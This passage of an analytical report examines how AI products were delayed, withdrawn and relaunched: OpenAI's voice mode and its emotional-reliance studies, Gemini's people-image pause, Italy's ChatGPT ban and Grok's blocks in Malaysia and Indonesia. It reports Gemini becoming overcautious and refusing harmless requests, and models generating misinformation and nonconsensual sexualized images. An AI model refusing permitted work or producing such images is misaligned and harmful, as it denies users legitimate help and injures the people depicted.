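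As with the GPT-2 detector, false alarms could make up a far larger share of stops in real use than in testing, because the fault is rare. If half the test samples were in a wrong voice, the classifier would have stopped about 4% of the normal ones. At that rate, if the model drifts into a wrong voice in one real conversation in 1,000, the classifier would correctly stop 100 out of 100,000 conversations and wrongly stop about 4,200. OpenAI has not published the mix of test samples, so the number of wrong stops could be much lower.

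The classifier is the clearest case in this episode of a fix that brought the release forward. The slower alternative was to train the model until it never drifted, and OpenAI still described the drift as a weakness in August, after the trial had begun. Unless OpenAI would have released the feature without a guard against drift, the classifier let the trial start sooner. It's impossible to say how much sooner, because nobody knows when the training would have succeeded.

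The classifier only checks whether a voice is on an approved list, so it can't catch a problem with an approved voice, as Sky had been.

### What OpenAI took out

The assistant sang during the May demonstration, as Axios noted when the trial began. For the trial, OpenAI instructed the model not to sing and built filters to block any output that contained music. The concern was copyright. Banning all singing is quick because the developer doesn't have to work out which songs are protected, but it also blocks songs that are out of copyright, such as old lullabies.

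OpenAI also blocked requests for erotic and violent speech, because it thought such material might be more evocative or harmful when spoken than when written. Like the singing ban, this restriction avoided the need to teach the model fine distinctions. OpenAI reported no measurements for either restriction, but said it would track how well the music safeguards worked and refine them.

Counting these as fixes overstates what the delay achieved. OpenAI released a voice mode in July, but users who had been waiting since May for singing or video still didn't have them.

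### Faults that OpenAI knew about at release

Poor sound quality, echoes, background noise and interruptions while the model spoke sometimes weakened the safeguards. OpenAI called this evidence anecdotal and said its remedies were at an early stage or still in development. Interruptions are a serious gap because letting users interrupt naturally was one of the feature's selling points.

Testers also got the model to repeat false claims and invent conspiracy theories, and worried that an emotional voice would make such claims more convincing. OpenAI had run a persuasion study with more than 3,800 people in US states where the Senate race was not close. Conversations with the voice model changed opinions 65% as much as conversations with a person did, and recorded AI clips had 78% of the effect of human ones. OpenAI rated the risk from voice as low. But the study compared the model with human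 speakers, while the testers worried that speech would be more persuasive than the same words in text.

Fixed voices stop the model from impersonating a particular person, but someone can still use it to call a stranger who thinks the caller is human. Axios' *OpenAI speeds ahead as it shifts to for-profit* (2024) describes a demonstration that autumn, when OpenAI opened its voice technology to other companies' software. An AI agent phoned a fictional candy store and ordered 400 chocolate-covered strawberries. When reporters asked about safeguards, OpenAI said it was not adding a watermark that would let software detect the voice. OpenAI's rules forbid deceiving people, but they are harder to enforce if the person called can't tell that anyone is breaking them.

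### Emotional reliance

The postponement notice had not mentioned the risk that people might become attached to a machine that talks like a person, but OpenAI discussed it in the system card. During early tests, some users spoke to the model as if they had a bond with it, and one said, "This is our last day together." OpenAI thought these cases looked harmless but wanted to know what would happen over longer periods. It suggested that a talking companion could help lonely people and also reduce their need for human company. It promised further research and released the feature without waiting for the results.

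The first large results came in March 2025, nearly eight months after the voice mode's trial began. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a controlled experiment by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three versions of ChatGPT: text only, a neutral and professional voice, or a warmer, more expressive one. They also gave each person daily personal topics, daily impersonal topics or a free choice. Participants had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Of 2,539 people recruited, 981 finished, about 109 in each of the nine groups.

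Fang and colleagues used questionnaires to measure loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use. On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but also less sociable. The study had no group without a chatbot, so the researchers could not rule out other causes, such as holidays or the time of year.

At equal amounts of use, the warm-voice and neutral-voice groups were both slightly less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than the text group. On the 1-to-5 dependence scale, scores were an estimated 0.11 points lower for the warm voice and 0.07 lower for the neutral one. The advantage faded among people who talked to the chatbot longer each day, and heavy users of the neutral voice socialized less and used the chatbot more compulsively than comparable text users.

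People used the text version for an average of 4.35 minutes a day, the neutral voice for 5.56 and the warm voice for 6.16. If a pleasant voice keeps people talking, and long conversations are bad for them, then comparing people at equal amounts of use hides part of the voice's effect.

It is also uncertain whether long conversations are bad for people. Participants who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable at the end, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, so a bad month could have made someone both lonelier and more likely to talk to ChatGPT. The researchers also didn't measure dependence or compulsive use until participants had been chatting for a week, so any change during that week is missing.

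Fang and colleagues gave each voice user one of two preset voices, Ember, which sounds male, or Sol, which sounds female. Participants whose assigned voice was of the opposite gender ended up lonelier and more dependent. They treat this exploratory result as a lead for later studies, but it suggests that a voice that avoids complaints about imitation can still affect the listener.

As part of the same project as the experiment, Phang and colleagues studied real ChatGPT users, running classifiers over more than 3 million conversations to find signs of emotional use, such as seeking support or expressing affection. Among about 6,000 heavy users of advanced voice mode, most rarely or never showed a given sign. In the top tenth, the signs appeared regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. An average can therefore hide problems in a small group of users.

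In a separate sample of nearly 400,000 conversations, most of these signs appeared three to ten times as often in voice as in text. In the experiment, though, the text group's conversations were more emotional overall. The most likely explanation is that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice. These signs were also slightly more common in the older voice mode than in the advanced one, so OpenAI would not have avoided the problem by keeping the old mode.

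### What OpenAI learned from two years of use

In July 2026 OpenAI introduced GPT-Live-1, a voice model that can listen and speak at the same time, along with a smaller version. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes safety tests based partly on how people had used advanced voice mode. One set used recordings from users who had agreed to share them, concentrating on cases where the old models had responded poorly. For another, OpenAI wrote difficult prompts based on its safety policies and converted them to speech.

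| Category | Old model, real prompts | GPT-Live-1, real prompts | Old model, synthetic prompts | GPT-Live-1, synthetic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit behavior | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |

OpenAI chose hard cases, so these scores don't measure how often either model fails in ordinary use. But they show that advanced voice mode still had considerable weaknesses two years after its release, including on illicit requests, where the 2024 tests with converted text had looked reassuring.

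The new model did much better than the old one on emotional reliance with synthetic prompts but slightly worse with real ones. The decline was not statistically significant, but OpenAI had built the real-prompt test around the old model's failures, which should have favored the new model. OpenAI's explanation is that real conversations are more ambiguous, have longer histories and include users who keep pushing the model toward an unsafe answer. Attachment also tends to develop over many conversations, so a test of single responses may miss much of it.

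OpenAI's red teamers also tested GPT-Live without its external filters. The new models complied with the rules on voice cloning and impersonation by default, and OpenAI focused its early effort on sexual content, self-harm and emotional reliance.

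## Withdrawn, rebuilt and relaunched: images of people in Gemini

Unlike OpenAI, which dealt with the main known risks of its voice mode before subscribers could use it, Google learned from its users after launch what was wrong with Gemini's pictures of people. Much of the trouble came from a safeguard Google had added to prevent stereotyped pictures.

### Three weeks online, six months off

Google added image generation to its chatbot Bard on 1 February 2024, according to the chatbot's *Release Notes*. Google renamed the chatbot Gemini a week later. Users typed a description in English, and Imagen 2, a separate Google model, produced the picture.

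Some users asked Gemini for Vikings, popes or Nazi-era German soldiers and got women and people of color. Others could not get a picture of a white person. Google paused all pictures of people on 22 February 2024, but users could still make pictures of other subjects (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*).

On 28 August, 188 days after the pause, Google announced that the feature would return over the coming days for paying users in English. Axios reported the announcement the same day in *Google updates Gemini's AI image creator and resumes generating people* (2024).

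### A safeguard applied in the wrong place

Image generators learn from existing pictures, so a vague request tends to produce a stereotype. Brookings' *Rendering misrepresentation* quotes a 2023 Bloomberg analysis of Stable Diffusion, which found that the model showed white men running companies, rarely showed women as doctors or judges, and showed dark-skinned men committing crimes. Google wanted to avoid results like these. Raghavan explained on 23 February that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, because someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog may want that variety.

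Raghavan gave two reasons for the failure. The tuning did not allow for requests where showing a range of people was plainly wrong, such as those about a particular period of history. And over time, the model became far more cautious than Google had intended, so it mistook harmless requests for sensitive ones and refused them. Raghavan did not explain whether "over time" meant during development or after launch, which matters because a test before launch can't catch a change that happens later.

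According to Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures*, Gemini rewrote users' requests to add diversity before passing them to the image model. Adding words for different genders and ethnicities produces a reasonable set of pictures when a user asks for a doctor, but a historically inaccurate one when the user asks for a German soldier in 1943. OpenAI's DALL-E 3 also rewrote prompts to add diversity, so the technique was not unusual. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, called Gemini's feature well-intended but said Google had applied it "too bluntly", according to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Google DeepMind CEO pledges Gemini will be back ‘in a few weeks’* (2024).

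A safeguard like this can do well in testing and still fail badly in use. Suppose 950 of 1,000 requests for images of people leave their appearance open, while the other 50 determine it by naming an ethnicity or a historical setting. A rule that adds variety to every request handles 95% of them properly. If a team tests the rule mostly on open requests, to see whether the stereotypes have gone, it will find few problems, but users will make the other kind of request and share the faulty pictures.

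*The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) introduces DoFaiR, a benchmark that measures how much historical accuracy an image model loses when its instructions call for diversity, for example in pictures of America's Founding Fathers. The proposed fix adds historical knowledge to those instructions. Nothing Google has published shows that it used this method, but the research suggests that developers can address the problem without building a new image model.

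Several people offered explanations for how Google missed the fault. Sergey Brin, one of the company's founders, blamed it mostly on "not thorough testing" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’*). Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, told Platformer that the problem was solvable but that Google's staff probably hadn't been given the resources to solve it in the time available. The statistician and writer Nate Silver was harsher, arguing in *Google abandoned "don't be evil"* that Google had rushed Gemini out months before it was ready and that its explanation didn't make sense.

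The first three of these charges could all be true. A rule that diversifies every image takes less work than one that can tell a general request from a historical one, and more testing would have shown that the simpler rule mishandled historical requests. If Google chose that rule to launch sooner, the 188 days it then lost may well exceed the time it had gained.

### Whether false history is a safety problem

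A picture of a female pope does not physically harm anyone, and Google's apology treated the episode largely as a failure of accuracy. Raghavan warned that Gemini would continue to make mistakes. Google left the chatbot's text answers running, although *Google CEO calls AI tool's controversial responses 'completely unacceptable'* (Albergotti, 2024) reported that users had found one equating Elon Musk's influence with Adolf Hitler's. Albergotti considered the faults technical and fixable, but thought the damage to Google's reputation might last longer.

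The refusals are harder to dismiss as a quality problem, because a tool that draws a Black teacher on request but not a white one treats people differently by race, whether or not the image is historical. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told staff that some responses had "shown bias" and that this was unacceptable.

Google's technical report on its next image model, *Imagen 3* (2024), lists the way a model represents people among the risks that can arise from innocent use. Google's red teamers looked for historical inaccuracies as well as harmful stereotypes. By that classification, the 2024 fault was a safety concern, though far less severe than the mass casualties in OpenAI's framework.

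Severity alone therefore doesn't explain why Google stopped the feature. The pictures were easy to share and needed no explanation, and they seemed to confirm what many conservatives already believed about technology companies. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the affair prompted a $90 billion selloff in the shares of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Senator Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, asked in a letter published by her office whether Google would commit to "prioritizing factual accuracy over ideological viewpoints" in future models. Google could also switch off pictures of people and keep the rest of the chatbot running, which was less disruptive than withdrawing Gemini's text answers would have been.

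### What Google changed

Google replaced Imagen 2 with Imagen 3 across the Gemini app. Google's relaunch post also mentioned technical improvements to the product, better sets of test prompts, red teaming and clear product principles, but described none of them. Engadget's *Gemini will soon generate AI images of people again* says the new model has guardrails against overcorrecting for diversity, which is more specific than anything in Google's post.

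The post did spell out what Gemini would not make:

- photorealistic pictures of identifiable people
- pictures of minors
- excessively gory, violent or sexual scenes

None of these bans addresses the fault that had led Google to withdraw the feature. Two already existed in principle, since Raghavan had explained in February that Google tuned the original version to avoid violent or sexually explicit images and depictions of real people. Only the ban on images of minors was missing from his account.

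The bans made a scandal over deepfakes less likely. Engadget contrasted the rule on identifiable people with the deepfakes that users were making with Grok. But the bans also blocked harmless uses. A parent could not make a birthday card with a child on it, and a teacher could not illustrate a story about a school.

Before Google launches a model like Imagen 3, its internal Responsibility and Safety Council reviews the test results and decides whether to release it. Google then reviews each product that uses the model. Outsiders helped test Imagen 3, some with methods they designed themselves, but they reported to Google, which did not include their findings in its technical report.

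### What Google measured

Google published several comparisons of the two image models. In one, a team separate from the developers generated 100 pictures for each of 140 professions and sorted the people in them by apparent gender, age and skin tone. The team rated skin tone on the Monk scale, which runs from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest). In another, the developers made general requests for pictures of people and counted how often all the pictures from the same request fell into a single category.

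| Measure | Imagen 2 | Imagen 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Professions: skin tones 1 to 3 | 71% | 59% |
| Professions: skin tones 9 and 10 | 0% | 0.3% |
| Professions: people who appear female | 30% | 36% |
| Professions: apparent women who look under 35 | 94% | 86% |
| General requests: all pictures show the same apparent gender | 50% | 15% |
| General requests: all pictures show the same skin-tone group | 26% | 20% |

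Imagen 3 showed a wider range of people, but it still favored men and light skin. At a rate of 0.3%, the two darkest skin tones would appear in about 42 of the 14,000 pictures of professions. Stereotyping, the problem Google's original safeguard was meant to solve, therefore remained after the relaunch. The 2024 fault was the opposite problem, in which Gemini showed variety where there should have been none.

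For the same reason, these figures are of little use in judging whether Google had fixed that fault. A model could improve on every line of the table and still depict Nazis as racially diverse. The relevant test checked whether each picture matched the group named or implied in the request, including historical groups. Google reports in one sentence that the model "matched user expected behavior". It does not give the number of requests, the failure rate or the score that Imagen 2 would have received. It also did not publish how often the model refused harmless requests, the second fault that Raghavan had described.

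These tests also covered the image model on its own. The fault had arisen in the Gemini app, which rewrote requests before passing them to Imagen 2, and Google warns in *Imagen 3* that products using the model may perform differently. A better image model may have helped indirectly, because the app has less need to add anything to a request for doctors if the model already produces a fair range of them. But the published results don't show what the app did with requests after August 2024.

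### A few weeks became six months

On 26 February, four days after the pause, Hassabis said in Barcelona that Google hoped to have the feature back in the "next couple of weeks, few weeks" (Faus, 2024, *Google aims to relaunch Gemini AI image tool in a few weeks*). Bloomberg's *DeepMind Chief Says Google’s Bungled AI Faces Feature Is Returning Soon* quotes him as hoping for a return "in a very short order". If "a few weeks" meant four, Google would have restored the feature by 25 March. Google announced the relaunch 156 days after that date.

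Pichai was more careful and gave no date. In a memo to staff the next evening, which Albergotti printed in full, he promised to keep working "for however long it takes". He said Gemini had already improved substantially on a wide range of prompts. He promised changes to Google's structure, product guidelines and launch process, which could easily take longer than a technical repair.

In remarks that Quiroz-Gutierrez reported on 4 March, Brin said that anyone trying Gemini over the past week should find it "at least 80% better" on the test cases Google had covered. He may have meant text answers, since he had just been discussing them and the public could not then make pictures of people. Even if he meant pictures, the figure leaves out every case Google hadn't thought to test, and those cases had caused the original problem.

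These remarks suggest that Google's leaders at first expected to repair the existing product quickly. Google has not said whether the repair proved harder than they thought or they decided to wait for something better.

### Whether the repair or the new model came last

Google brought back pictures of people with a new image model, Imagen 3, so the repair may not have been the last thing holding up the relaunch, as it normally would be after a withdrawal. Google had previewed Imagen 3 at its developer conference in May 2024, so some version of it existed more than three months before the relaunch.

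If Google had finished the repair in the spring and then waited for Imagen 3, a faster repair would have saved no time. The joint announcement of Imagen 3 and pictures of people fits this account, as does the release log, which lists both on 9 October, six weeks after the announcement. That may be when the rollout finished, since it started in August according to other accounts.

Google gave Imagen 3 to all Gemini users but at first let only subscribers generate images of people. Free users had the new model for months before they could do the same, so something other than the model was the last blocker for them. Google may have wanted to watch a smaller group first, and it did promise to learn from early users' feedback. That motive would make the unresolved safety concern the last blocker. Google may also have wanted to sell subscriptions, which would make the last blocker a business decision.

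Competition gave Google a reason to hurry. While Gemini's feature was offline, users could make pictures of people with DALL-E 3 or Midjourney, and by August they could use Grok, which had looser rules. Google still kept the feature offline for six months. If it was otherwise ready for any of that time, Google's waiver date was later than competition alone would suggest. Google also had reasons to wait, since a second round of false pictures would have embarrassed it more than the first, and Gemini could still draw everything except people.

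The full rebuild took about five months longer than the quick repair Hassabis expected. But the staged relaunch saved time for subscribers, who got access about six months earlier than if Google had waited until the feature was ready for everyone.

### How access widened

The table shows who could make pictures of people in Gemini at each stage.

| Date | Access to pictures of people |
|---|---|
| 1 February 2024 | Users writing in English |
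| 22 February 2024 | Nobody |
| 28 August 2024 | Return announced for paying users in English |
| 9 October 2024 | Release log lists the feature for Gemini Advanced subscribers |
| 21 October 2024 | Release log lists it for business customers who pay for the Gemini add-on |
| Early February 2025 | Gemini in Gmail, Docs, Slides and other Google programs |
| Late February 2025 | Some free accounts |

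Li reported the last two steps in *Imagen 3 people generation starts appearing for free Gemini users*. Google's release log has no entry for the start of free access, so the feature returned to the general public about a year after the pause with much less publicity than the relaunch. Landi (2024) reported in *Google updates AI image generation tools following inaccuracy incident* that Google had promised in August to bring it to more users and languages soon.

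### Real faces return

In August 2024, Google ruled out photorealistic pictures of identifiable people. On 26 August 2025, it launched an image-editing model, nicknamed Nano Banana, that lets people upload photographs and change them with a written request. Google promised in its log that the model would keep users' looks more consistent when they uploaded a selfie, so that they could "star in any adventure". Realistic edits that keep a person's face recognizable are the kind of picture Google had ruled out in 2024.

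Google extended the idea in May 2026 with Gemini Omni, a video model that lets adult subscribers create an avatar that looks and sounds like them. The release log, which runs to July 2026, contains no announcement lifting the 2024 ban on identifiable people or either of the other two bans. In practice, Google relaxed the ban on identifiable people by adding features that it would have prohibited.

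There is a reasonable case for the change, because the ban protected people from fake pictures made without their consent, and someone who uploads their own selfie has consented. But a selfie looks much like any other photograph of a face, and the log entry includes no explanation of how Gemini would determine whether the person in the picture is the person who uploaded it.

Platformer had argued in 2024 that chatbots' restrictions should be loosened, since nobody blames Photoshop for the offensive pictures people make with it. On that view, the original ban was too strict, and people who want deceptive pictures will find another tool anyway. But Gemini can make a picture from a written request, without the skill that Photoshop requires.

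### Deceptive and sexualized pictures

Google released a stronger version, Nano Banana Pro, on 20 November 2025. The next day, Ricker (2025) reported in *Google’s Nano Banana Pro generates excellent conspiracy fuel* that Gemini had readily produced images of a second gunman at the site of John F. Kennedy's assassination, the White House on fire, and Mickey Mouse flying a plane into the Twin Towers. Ricker noted that Gemini usually had heavy filters against such images.

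*Google's New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader* (Chomnalez and Rubinson, 2025) reports a more systematic test of the model for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. The testers asked for pictures to support 30 false claims about politicians, public health and well-known brands, and Gemini produced one for every claim. The audit measures how easily someone can make such pictures, but not how many people have done so or how many viewers believed them. In *Introducing Nano Banana Pro*, Google also advertised the model's ability to put legible text into pictures, which is as useful for fake headlines and documents as it is for posters.

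The 2024 failure and the second gunman both involve false history, but in 2024 Gemini gave false pictures to users who had asked for accurate ones, while in 2025 users asked for a false picture and got it. Google had developed Imagen 3 to follow requests as closely as possible and told users at the relaunch that they would "remain in control". That approach is a sensible answer to the 2024 fault, but it does not stop a user who wants to deceive, so preventing deception is left to the filters. There is no evidence that the repair weakened them.

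Sexualized pictures, which later got Grok into trouble with regulators, are a different fault. Google notes in *Imagen 3* that researchers had seen some image models sexualize women and girls when nobody asked for it. Google tested for this before release and found that, with its recommended filters on, Imagen 3 broke the rules about as often as Imagen 2, or less often, but it did not publish the rates.

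## Release after meeting a regulator's demands: ChatGPT in Italy and Grok in Southeast Asia

Google decided when Gemini was ready to generate images of people again, and outsiders can't tell what determined the date. The timing is easier to explain when a regulator takes a product offline. The regulator may put its conditions in writing, so anyone can compare them with what the company did. The product also still works in other countries, and the company can't lawfully waive the concern on its own, so the product's return date should depend on F, the day the company meets the regulator's conditions.

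### The order that closed ChatGPT in Italy

On 20 March 2023, a software bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of paying subscribers, including 440 Italians. OpenAI fixed the bug the same day, but press reports about it led Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, to examine the whole service. On 30 March the Garante's president issued an urgent order that temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy.

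Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision that later closed the investigation, lists the four concerns behind that order:

- OpenAI had not properly told people, whether or not they used ChatGPT, how it used their data.
- It had no legal basis for training its models on personal data. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows companies to use such data only on certain grounds, such as consent.
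- ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people.
- OpenAI did not check users' ages, although it had set a minimum age of 13.

OpenAI had 20 days to explain what it was doing to comply, and it blocked access to ChatGPT from Italy, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Sam Altman said the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023). ChatGPT had 1.8 million monthly users in Italy at the time.

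### Seven demands before reopening, two after

On 3 April OpenAI offered to meet, and its executives spoke to the Garante by video two days later. On 11 April the Garante issued nine demands, set out in Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). OpenAI had to meet the first seven by 30 April, and the ban would lapse on the day it met them. The last two had later deadlines.

| Demand | Deadline | OpenAI's response |
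|---|---|---|
| Explain to users and non-users how training uses their data | 30 April | Published a notice in its privacy policy and help center |
| Let people object to training on data obtained from third parties | 30 April | Put a form online for people in Europe |
| Let people correct false information about themselves, or delete their data if correction is impossible | 30 April | Took requests by form or email, but was still researching correction |
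| Show the notice before sign-up, and to existing users on their return | 30 April | Added links to the home, login and sign-up pages, and a window for existing users |
| Stop citing a contract as the legal basis for training on users' data | 30 April | Cited its "legitimate interest" instead |
| Let users object to training on their own conversations | 30 April | Offered an opt-out form |
| Ask users' ages and turn away minors | 30 April | Turned away under-13s and asked older minors to confirm a parent's consent |
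| Run an information campaign in the main Italian media | 15 May | Placed newspaper notices and gave an interview |
| Submit a plan to verify ages | 31 May, for use by 30 September | Hired an outside company, Yoti |

Legitimate interest is a legal ground for using data without consent when a company has a genuine need that people's rights don't outweigh. The Garante had let OpenAI choose between this ground and consent, but kept the power to examine the choice later.

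OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met the first seven demands, and it reopened ChatGPT in Italy that day. ANSA's *ChatGPT available in Italy again* (2023) quotes a company spokesman as saying that OpenAI had "met or clarified" the issues. The word "clarified" was needed because OpenAI could not yet reliably correct what the model wrote about a person. The Garante had allowed for this by accepting deletion instead.

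The age check was also looser than the Garante had asked for. Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023), a summary of the demands, said that new users would have to declare that they were over 18. OpenAI also let in users aged 13 to 17 who said that a parent had agreed. The Garante still let the service reopen, and it later counted the age check in OpenAI's favor when it set a fine. Both versions relied on what users typed, so a 12-year-old could get in by entering an earlier birth year.

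OpenAI could meet all seven demands by changing its website, forms and legal terms, without retraining the model, which helps explain why it finished so quickly. OpenAI applied many of the changes across Europe, so people outside Italy benefited too, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*.

### What set the reopening date

ChatGPT reopened 29 days after the Garante's order. The Garante took 12 days to put its conditions in writing, and OpenAI met them in the next 17. OpenAI may have started work on the changes sooner, because it had offered to cooperate in letters of 6 and 7 April.

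The regulator's conditions were almost certainly the last thing keeping ChatGPT out of Italy. ChatGPT was running normally in other countries, and the ban ended when OpenAI complied, regardless of the deadline. If OpenAI had finished a week earlier, Italians could have had ChatGPT back a week earlier. OpenAI saved two days by not using all the time it had.

The Garante saved much more time by dividing its demands. If it had kept ChatGPT closed until age verification was running, and OpenAI had used all the time allowed, the service would have returned on 30 September, 155 days later than it did. OpenAI would probably have worked faster with its Italian business at stake, so the time saved was probably less than 155 days.

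But once ChatGPT was back, the Garante had less leverage over its remaining demands. It had required OpenAI to agree the content of the information campaign with it in advance and to use radio and television as well as newspapers and the internet. On 15 May, OpenAI reported that it had placed notices in the print editions of two newspapers, *La Repubblica* and *La Stampa*, and that *La Repubblica* had interviewed its technology chief, Mira Murati. OpenAI had also made a page for its website and proposed producing a video with the Garante. The Garante objected that it had not been consulted. OpenAI then offered radio and television messages, and in June the Garante said the newspaper and television plans were below expectations.

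OpenAI said it had misread the order, had little time and lacked staff experienced in such campaigns. Those reasons may be true, but the company had met seven other demands in 17 days while ChatGPT was offline.

OpenAI did better on age verification, which also came after the reopening. On 29 September, a day before the deadline, it told the Garante it had chosen Yoti. After a short trial, it settled on three methods for Italian users: a selfie from which software estimates age, a scan of an identity document, or a small temporary charge to a credit card. Yoti reported an average error of 1.79 years for the selfie method, which is accurate enough to identify most young children but not to tell a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old.

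### The fine and the concern that stayed open

When ChatGPT reopened, the Garante welcomed the changes and said its investigation would continue. In its decision of 2 November 2024, which it published that December, it fined OpenAI €15 million, about 1.58% of the company's 2023 revenue. The fine had three parts:

- €9 million for failing to inform people, to show that it had chosen a legal basis before it began training, and to check ages
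- €5.68 million for the information campaign
- €320,000 for not reporting the March 2023 data leak to the Garante

The first and third parts punished OpenAI for its conduct before the reopening. For example, the earliest document OpenAI could produce on its legal basis for using personal data was a draft dated 24 February 2023, nearly three months after ChatGPT's launch. OpenAI argued that it had released ChatGPT as a research preview and that the GDPR applied only once Europeans took up ChatGPT as a service. The Garante replied that a company must comply with the law before it starts using personal data, whether or not its product succeeds.

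More than a third of the fine, €5.68 million, was for a failure after the reopening that concerned one of the two demands the Garante had agreed to postpone. The Garante also ordered OpenAI to run a new six-month campaign.

The Garante ruled on three of its four original concerns, but not on accuracy. More than 18 months after ChatGPT's return, it described that problem as far from resolved. OpenAI said that no language model could be 100% accurate, and that it warned users about errors and kept working to reduce them. The Garante treated the errors as a continuing violation and passed that part of the case to Ireland's data protection authority. This is the clearest remaining risk in the Italian case, and the Garante knew about it when it let ChatGPT return. It had asked for a way to correct or delete false statements about people, but had not required ChatGPT to make fewer of them as a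 condition of access.

### Why a court annulled the fine

Under the GDPR, a company whose services cross EU borders deals mainly with the data protection authority of the country where it has its main European office. OpenAI set up an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the Italian order. The Irish authority recognized the subsidiary as OpenAI's European base on 15 February 2024, less than three weeks after the Garante began formal proceedings for a fine.

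The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that had ended by then, and that only continuing ones, such as inaccuracy, fell to Ireland's regulator. On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026), a court of first instance, rejected that distinction and annulled the whole decision, including the order for a new campaign. It relied on a 2019 opinion by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities. Under that opinion, a pending case moves to the lead authority if the company establishes a European base before the final decision. The court added that regulators elsewhere had already sent their OpenAI files to Ireland.

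OpenAI had raised ten objections, and the court decided only the first. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) cites the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga, who stress that the judge never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR. The ruling therefore doesn't clear OpenAI of the violations, but OpenAI faces no Italian penalty for them. The ruling also doesn't undo the changes OpenAI made in April 2023 to get ChatGPT back online.

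### Grok's return to Malaysia and Indonesia

Grok runs inside X, Elon Musk's social network, as well as in its own app. In January 2026 it attracted worldwide criticism because people were using it to make sexualized pictures of others without their consent. Indonesia became the first country to block it on 10 January (Nangoy, 2026, *Indonesia becomes first country to block xAI tool Grok*). Malaysia's communications regulator followed a day later, citing repeated misuse that included images of women and minors. The Philippines announced a ban on 15 January.

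According to RSIS (2026), a research institute in Singapore, the authorities would lift the blocks once X and xAI showed that they complied with national law and had stronger safeguards against abuse. These terms are much broader than the Garante's. A company can tell when it has met a demand to put a form on its website, but "stronger safeguards" could mean anything from a new filter to the removal of image editing.

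Malaysian officials met X's representatives on 21 January and lifted the block two days later, 12 days after imposing it. Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026) quotes the regulator as saying X had "confirmed" that the required security measures were in place. The regulator had evidently told X what it wanted, but its stated reason for lifting the block was X's own assurance. It had also appointed solicitors to start legal proceedings (The Sun Malaysia, *Malaysia lifts suspension on Musk's Grok chatbot*, 2026), which gave X another reason to cooperate.

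Indonesia announced on 1 February, 22 days after its block, that it was restoring access to Grok. X had sent the communications minister a letter. According to MLex's *Indonesia to conditionally restore Grok access after X Corp compliance pledge* (2026), it listed stronger technical protections, limits on certain features, stricter internal policies, and procedures for responding to incidents. Accounts differ on how much X had already done. VOI's *X Corp Agree to Comply with Indonesian Law* reports that X claimed to have put several measures in place, but an official quoted in Antara's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions* spoke of "concrete plans" for improvement.

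Both countries restored access on the basis of assurances. Checking whether the safeguards worked would require repeating the kinds of request that had caused the scandal, using accounts in each country, and counting how often Grok still complied. Daily Tribune's *Malaysia lifts Grok ban* (2026) questioned whether Philippine officials would verify the promised safeguards before following Malaysia.

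The date a regulator lifts a block doesn't always show when the fix was ready. Malaysia restored access to Grok on 23 January, nine days before Indonesia did. If X had made the same changes for both countries, Grok was no more dangerous in Indonesia than in Malaysia on that date, and the remaining nine days went into letters and official review, which faster engineering would not have shortened. But X may have used the time to add something Indonesia had asked for, in which case Indonesia was still waiting for the fix.

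A national block also protects people only partially while it lasts. It stops people in Malaysia from using Grok, but a user in another country can still make a sexualized picture of a Malaysian woman and post it where her neighbors will see it. Preventing such pictures requires a change to Grok itself.

### Checking the conditions and keeping control

| | ChatGPT in Italy | Grok in Malaysia | Grok in Indonesia |
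|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator acted | 30 March 2023 | 11 January 2026 | 10 January 2026 |
| Access restored | 28 April 2023 | 23 January 2026 | 1 February 2026 (announced) |
| Days between | 29 | 12 | 22 |
| Ground for reopening | OpenAI's report that it had met seven listed demands | X's confirmation that safeguards were in place | X's written commitments |
| Control afterward | Further urgent action possible; investigation continued | Continued monitoring | Conditional access under supervision |

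The Garante also relied on a company's report, but anyone with a web browser could check most of what OpenAI reported. A journalist could open the notice, fill in the objection form and try to sign up as a 12-year-old. It was harder to check what happened after someone submitted a form, such as whether OpenAI removed that person's data from later training.

The Italian conditions were easy to check partly because they required little change in what ChatGPT wrote. Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked Grok over its images. To judge those, a regulator has to go beyond reading a privacy policy and use testers, a set of prompts and a standard for how many failures it will accept. The demands that are easiest to check often have the least to do with the model's behavior, so a regulator that wants to restore access quickly and on clear terms may leave the harder problem for later, as the Garante did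 with accuracy.

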